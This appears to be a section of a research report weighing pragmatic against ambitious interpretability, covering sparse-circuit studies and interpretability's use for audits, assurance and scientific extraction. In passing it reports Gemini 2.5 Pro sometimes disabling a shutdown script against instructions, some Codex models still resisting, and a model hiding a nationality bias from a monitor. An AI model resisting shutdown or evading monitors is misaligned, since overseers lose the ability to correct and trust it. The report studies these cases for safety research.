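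Developers can still make an ordinary flaw harder to find. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loans. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to favour those nationalities in ways the monitor missed. Smith and colleagues think this was probably a simple learned habit, with no plan to conceal anything. Similarly, if the blood-test network's developers trained it to lower the score of their probe for hospital identity, it might keep using the shortcut in a form the probe no longer detects. They can avoid this by keeping the probe out of training, but that wouldn't stop a capable model from hiding a flaw on its own.

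## How does the answer depend on pragmatic or ambitious goals?

Researchers also disagree about how much of a model anyone needs to understand. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and it urged other researchers to do the same. Within a week, Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal Nanda's team was giving up. Both sides write mostly about safety and say little about extraction, but they are arguing about what partial understanding is good for, so much of what they say applies to extraction too.

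### What the DeepMind team proposes

The team asks researchers to start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to making advanced AI go well, and pair it with a proxy task they can measure on a current model. If the North Star is to stop models behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. Researchers should choose a task on which success would change their minds about whether they are making progress, and keep checking that it still would. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on an easy benchmark but miss most real deception.

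She should also try the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve the model's internals. The team's own example is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was working through maths problems on a computer and knew that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and it seemed confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown did, Gemini always complied. They never needed to look at an activation. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist after this change.)

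The team's preference for proxy tasks comes largely from its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, and for the first half of the year it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant for practical use. The researchers learned more once they tested SAEs on specific tasks. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but do worse than probes and steering when the researcher already knows which concept she wants. One unexpected finding was a set of features that represent whether the model has information about the person or thing under discussion. Steering with these features could make a model invent facts, or claim not to know the answer to a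 simple question.

Google DeepMind gives several reasons for moving away from full reverse-engineering. SAEs still make large errors, with no sign that this will change. Self-repair makes experiments on components hard to interpret. Models now reason at length, choosing each word with some randomness and using tools along the way, so a full account of one pass through the network would explain only a small part of what they do. Networks designed to be easy to understand seem unlikely to become cheap enough for leading developers. The team calls the ambitious goal "one bet among several" and doesn't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should drop it. It wants people to judge this work by the same standard as other work, which is whether it helps with tasks.

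Pragmatic researchers disagree about when to use objective tasks. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic ran the steering tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinks such tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end but don't help much in reaching it. Those tests began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Another project he supervised started from the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the chatbot's usual persona, and only then turned to tasks such as resisting jailbreaks. The DeepMind team recommends stopping after about two weeks to look for a test, but accepts that Lindsey's approach works for him, because his researchers have good judgement and are often the first to look inside a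 new model, when there is plenty to find. Many scientific models would also offer plenty to find, since few people have examined them.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao compares the choice to two ways of finding a fault in software. A programmer can add commands that print values and learn a little from each run, or she can use a debugger to stop the program and inspect its state directly. He writes that people who switch to the debugger suddenly notice many wrong assumptions they hadn't realised they were making. If full understanding of a network worked like this, it would help most with open-ended audits, where the auditor doesn't know which assumption to question.

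Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that the people using them are hoping they last long enough. The DeepMind team replies that it's hard to know what will carry over, and that much of what interpretability researchers study doesn't carry over well either. Neither side has much evidence on this, since nobody can test a method on models that don't exist yet.

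### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao's main evidence that his programme is making progress comes from his own team. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, nearly all the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are nonzero, so each neuron connects to a great many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one weight in 1,000 left. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, so this training discourages superposition.

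The researchers then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave each node (a neuron, or one entry in the lists of numbers that the network's parts exchange) a switch that, when off, fixed the node at its average value over the training text. For each choice, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that had to stay on to keep the model accurate.

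The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket detector over the n tokens so far,

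d = (1/n) Σ oᵢ,

where oᵢ is roughly 1 if token i is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and closes two brackets if d is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a list inside a list gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list goes on for 40 tokens, d falls to 0.05 and the model should close only one bracket. (The numbers are invented.) The researchers tested this prediction and the model did fail on long lists. So did dense models of similar ability, which nobody had taken apart. This is a small example of what Gao hopes for, since understanding one network revealed a weakness in others.

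### How far the circuits have come

Gao measures progress against a circuit that other researchers described in 2022, for a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Faumi (2026) reports in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* that the circuit has 26 attention heads.

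| | 2022 circuit for indirect objects | 2025 circuit for quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an ordinary dense model | A model trained with mostly zero weights |
| Size | 26 attention heads of 64 channels each | 12 nodes and 9 connections |
| Layers of neurons | Not explained | Included |
| Values that replace the rest of the model | Averages over examples of the task | Averages over the whole training text |

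The older circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, which is over 250 times fewer. The older circuit also leaves out something important. When Faumi removed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest weights, all 26 heads remained, but the model preferred the wrong name and was right only 17.7% of the time.

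The factor of 250 overstates the new method's advantage, because Gao's team explained networks that it had trained to be explainable. He acknowledges this, though he guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. A fairer comparison is between sparse and dense models that predict text equally well. When Gao and colleagues applied the same search to both, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

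Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have instead tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one that is already trained. They train the sparse model together with "bridges", simple functions that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, and the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test worked less well. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow subject such as deception, which wouldn't explain the whole dense model but might support a safety case.

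Results from 2026 suggest that small, clean circuits are still a long way from full understanding. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights a person could understand one at a time, without choosing a task first. They removed a weight, found the text on which the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule f for when the weight matters. They then put the weight back only where the rule applied. If L₀ is the intact model's average error, L₁ the error without the weight, and L_f the error with the weight restored according to the rule, then

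recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

Suppose removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.008, and restoring it only after opening quotation marks lowers the error to 2.001. That recovers 0.875 of the increase. A rule passed if it recovered at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 0.25, and the rule applied to at most half of the text. The last condition excluded the rule "always".

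On text that the language model hadn't seen, about 15% of the remaining weights in the OpenAI model reliably passed, as did just under 10% in another sparse model. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training therefore helps a great deal, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that holds up. Many of those weights barely affect the output, and some may make sense only in groups, so the low pass rates are less serious than they look. But even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter passed.

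Redundancy is another problem. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reproduced a small model's prediction almost fully for 14 of 16 prompts. But for five of the 16, removing the circuit left the predicted word with more than a fifth of its original probability, apparently because other pathways supported it. A researcher can learn something true from such a circuit about how the model reaches its answer, but she could be badly misled if she relies on removing it to disable a behaviour.

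It also isn't clear how well the approach scales. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same kind of training on a model with 416 million parameters, but keeps at least a tenth of the weights and trains only on steps in formal proofs. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes image models whose circuits became larger after pruning. This doesn't contradict Gao's result, because pruning a network is different from training it to be sparse from the start, but it shows that more zero weights don't necessarily make a network simpler.

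### Objections to pragmatism

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, worries that the pragmatic way of choosing projects will discourage people from doing the most important science. He argues that if researchers must explain beforehand how their work will be useful within ten years, they will drop questions they would pursue only out of curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of a theory before inventing it. He also thinks much of AI safety has settled for marginal improvements and given up on solving the underlying problem, although he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of that work.

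One reply to Ngo was that the vast majority of progress is marginal, and that many people sincerely expect such work to reduce the risk a lot. The DeepMind team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team suspects that researchers already do more of it than they should because they enjoy it. Ngo's historical examples leave out the curious people whose questions led nowhere. The examples are a good reason for a field to keep some people on long-term questions, but they don't show that any particular researcher's question is a good one.

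A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes a more specific complaint. It says a project can be judged by whether researchers learned something real about a model or by whether they improved some chosen measure. A project could in theory succeed at both, but the post argues that in practice the measure becomes the main standard because it is easier to see, and researchers who study internals then have to compete with people who skip that work. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the autoencoder's description, so the method doesn't count as understanding. It can also invent details, so it may not be a safe monitor either.

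This danger is real, but proxy tasks can avoid it. Google DeepMind counts the 2025 auditing game as a proxy task, and winning it required working out a model's hidden objective. The team also accepts as a proxy task any prediction that would fail if the researcher's explanation were wrong. How serious the objection to natural language autoencoders is depends on how their descriptions are used. An auditor who can check an invented detail by talking to the model loses only a few minutes, but the same uncertainty would rule out using the descriptions to show that a model has no bad intentions.

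A commenter on Gao's post raised what may be the most serious problem for the pragmatists. Many of their methods act on a signal of bad behaviour, which creates pressure to hide that signal, and the commenter expects this to limit how useful the methods can ever be. Ambitious interpretability might have a higher limit, because developers who understood the cause of a problem could fix that cause instead of pushing against the signal. That seems plausible, but no one has yet fixed a serious problem in a leading model this way.

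### Objections to ambition

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues against trying to explain neural networks from their smallest parts. He compares them to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and he reasons that nobody would have needed such a large model if a paragraph could capture what it does. A shorter description has to leave things out, and these will mostly be unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

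He also thinks interpretability has a poor record. In one of his examples, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task, and those components did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. He describes the returns from a decade of interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". He made that claim in May 2025, before the tests on Sonnet 4.5 and most of the auditing results, and it would be hard to defend now.

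In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the general argument that networks are too complex to understand. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This counters the claim that interpretability is hopeless, but biologists rarely have to show that an organism contains nothing dangerous. Potts, a Stanford linguist who is enthusiastic about interpretability, concedes that it has "not really come close" to making AI safer. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on testing its behaviour for now and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

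Hendrycks still recommends looking inside models, by finding directions in the activations that correspond to properties such as honesty and using them to monitor and adjust models. These methods are much the same as the pragmatists' probes and steering. His objections therefore apply mainly to Gao's programme, and they are strongest against assurance, where a rare exception can be decisive.

One commenter objected that full understanding is unattainable because nobody can rule out hidden structure elsewhere in a network. This objection also applies mostly to assurance. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for answers that are probably right, it isn't clear why he should call the work ambitious. Gao says that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the payoff justifies the attempt. The commenter wants most ambitious projects to continue and suspects that the two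 agree about what to do next.

### Which programme suits which task

Neither side sorts the four tasks between the programmes, so the table is this report's own inference, with extraction divided in two.

| Task | What partial understanding can provide | What full understanding would add |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted audit | A tested probe or steering direction | Stronger grounds for saying "absent" |
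| Open-ended audit | Suspicions to test | Fewer problems that nobody reads about |
| Extracting one finding | Hypotheses to test on the world | Perhaps findings spread over many features |
| Extracting everything a model knows | An unfinished list | A complete list |
| Assurance | Support for one step in a safety case | The claim itself |

The sources come closest to matching these goals to kinds of audit at the two ends of the range. Nanda's advice for known concepts is in effect advice for targeted audits. At the other end, Google DeepMind says in a companion post that interpretability is good at qualitative insight but "weak at being complete or precise", so the team aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It wants to establish why a model did one suspicious thing, for example whether it was scheming or confused, without having to prove that the model is safe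 in general. So the pragmatists have largely given up on getting assurance from interpretability. Gao's programme still pursues the kind of understanding that assurance would need, although its results don't provide it yet.

Open-ended audits and the search for a single new finding both need tools for unsupervised discovery, which can bring up things nobody asked about. The DeepMind team recommends SAEs for this. Both also have ready-made proxy tasks: auditors can use the auditing game, and scientists extracting knowledge can check whether their tools recover facts that biologists already know. Neither auditing nor extraction requires full understanding of the model, though it would help by showing auditors problems and scientists patterns that current tools miss.

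### Does extraction need the ambitious programme?

People have extracted single findings from models without first understanding those models as a whole, although the idea of a microscope AI suggests that they would need to. The chess concepts, the Alzheimer's marker and the hypotheses about headlines all came from models that remain mostly unexplained. Amodei said in 2025 that models' predictions about DNA and proteins often give biologists no insight, but that recent papers had shown interpretability could help with this.

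Google DeepMind lists the method that Movva and colleagues used on headlines as promising research on extracting insights from large datasets. The Alzheimer's study also followed the DeepMind team's rule that researchers shouldn't state their final test purely in interpretability's terms, because its final test used fragment length itself in a second group of people.

Extraction fits the pragmatists' methods better than their priorities. The DeepMind team chooses projects for their effect on AI safety, and finding a new chess concept or blood marker would rarely qualify. This choice reflects the team's priorities and doesn't show how hard extraction is. The team says it would work roughly the same way with different goals.

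A scientist with one particular question, such as how a model predicts the shape of a protein, needs more than a list of interesting features. She might be able to use circuits like Gao's, restricted to that one ability. A mathematician commenting under his post asked whether researchers might end up with a good explanation for every small region of the data and none for the whole, but an explanation of one region would be enough for the protein question.

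Learning everything a model knows is the only version of extraction that clearly needs the ambitious programme. Saying that everything has been extracted means claiming that nothing else is there. This is the same kind of claim as a safety assurance, and hidden structure makes both hard to support. Olah's plan to translate a whole network into readable code is an example of this kind of extraction.

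Even the ambitious goal of extracting all of a model's knowledge tolerates more gaps than safety assurance does. In an introduction to his interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that it should help to pick up "90% of the concepts it is using 90% of the time". Suppose this means that researchers can read nine concepts in ten, each on nine occasions out of ten. After three independent looks, a scientist would have seen 99.9% of the readable concepts, or nearly 90% of what the model knows, and would have achieved most of her goal. An auditor with the same tools would never see a dangerous plan in the unreadable tenth, however often she looked.

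Some knowledge may be out of reach for both programmes. The DeepMind team suspects that networks combine a prominent structure, which people can follow, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks researchers have so far succeeded only with the structure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018, quoted in AI Frontiers, when he said that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. The blood-test network might likewise rely on thousands of faint cues that mean little without one another. In that case, even if Gao's programme succeeded completely, a doctor who read the result would have nothing to look for in a blood sample.
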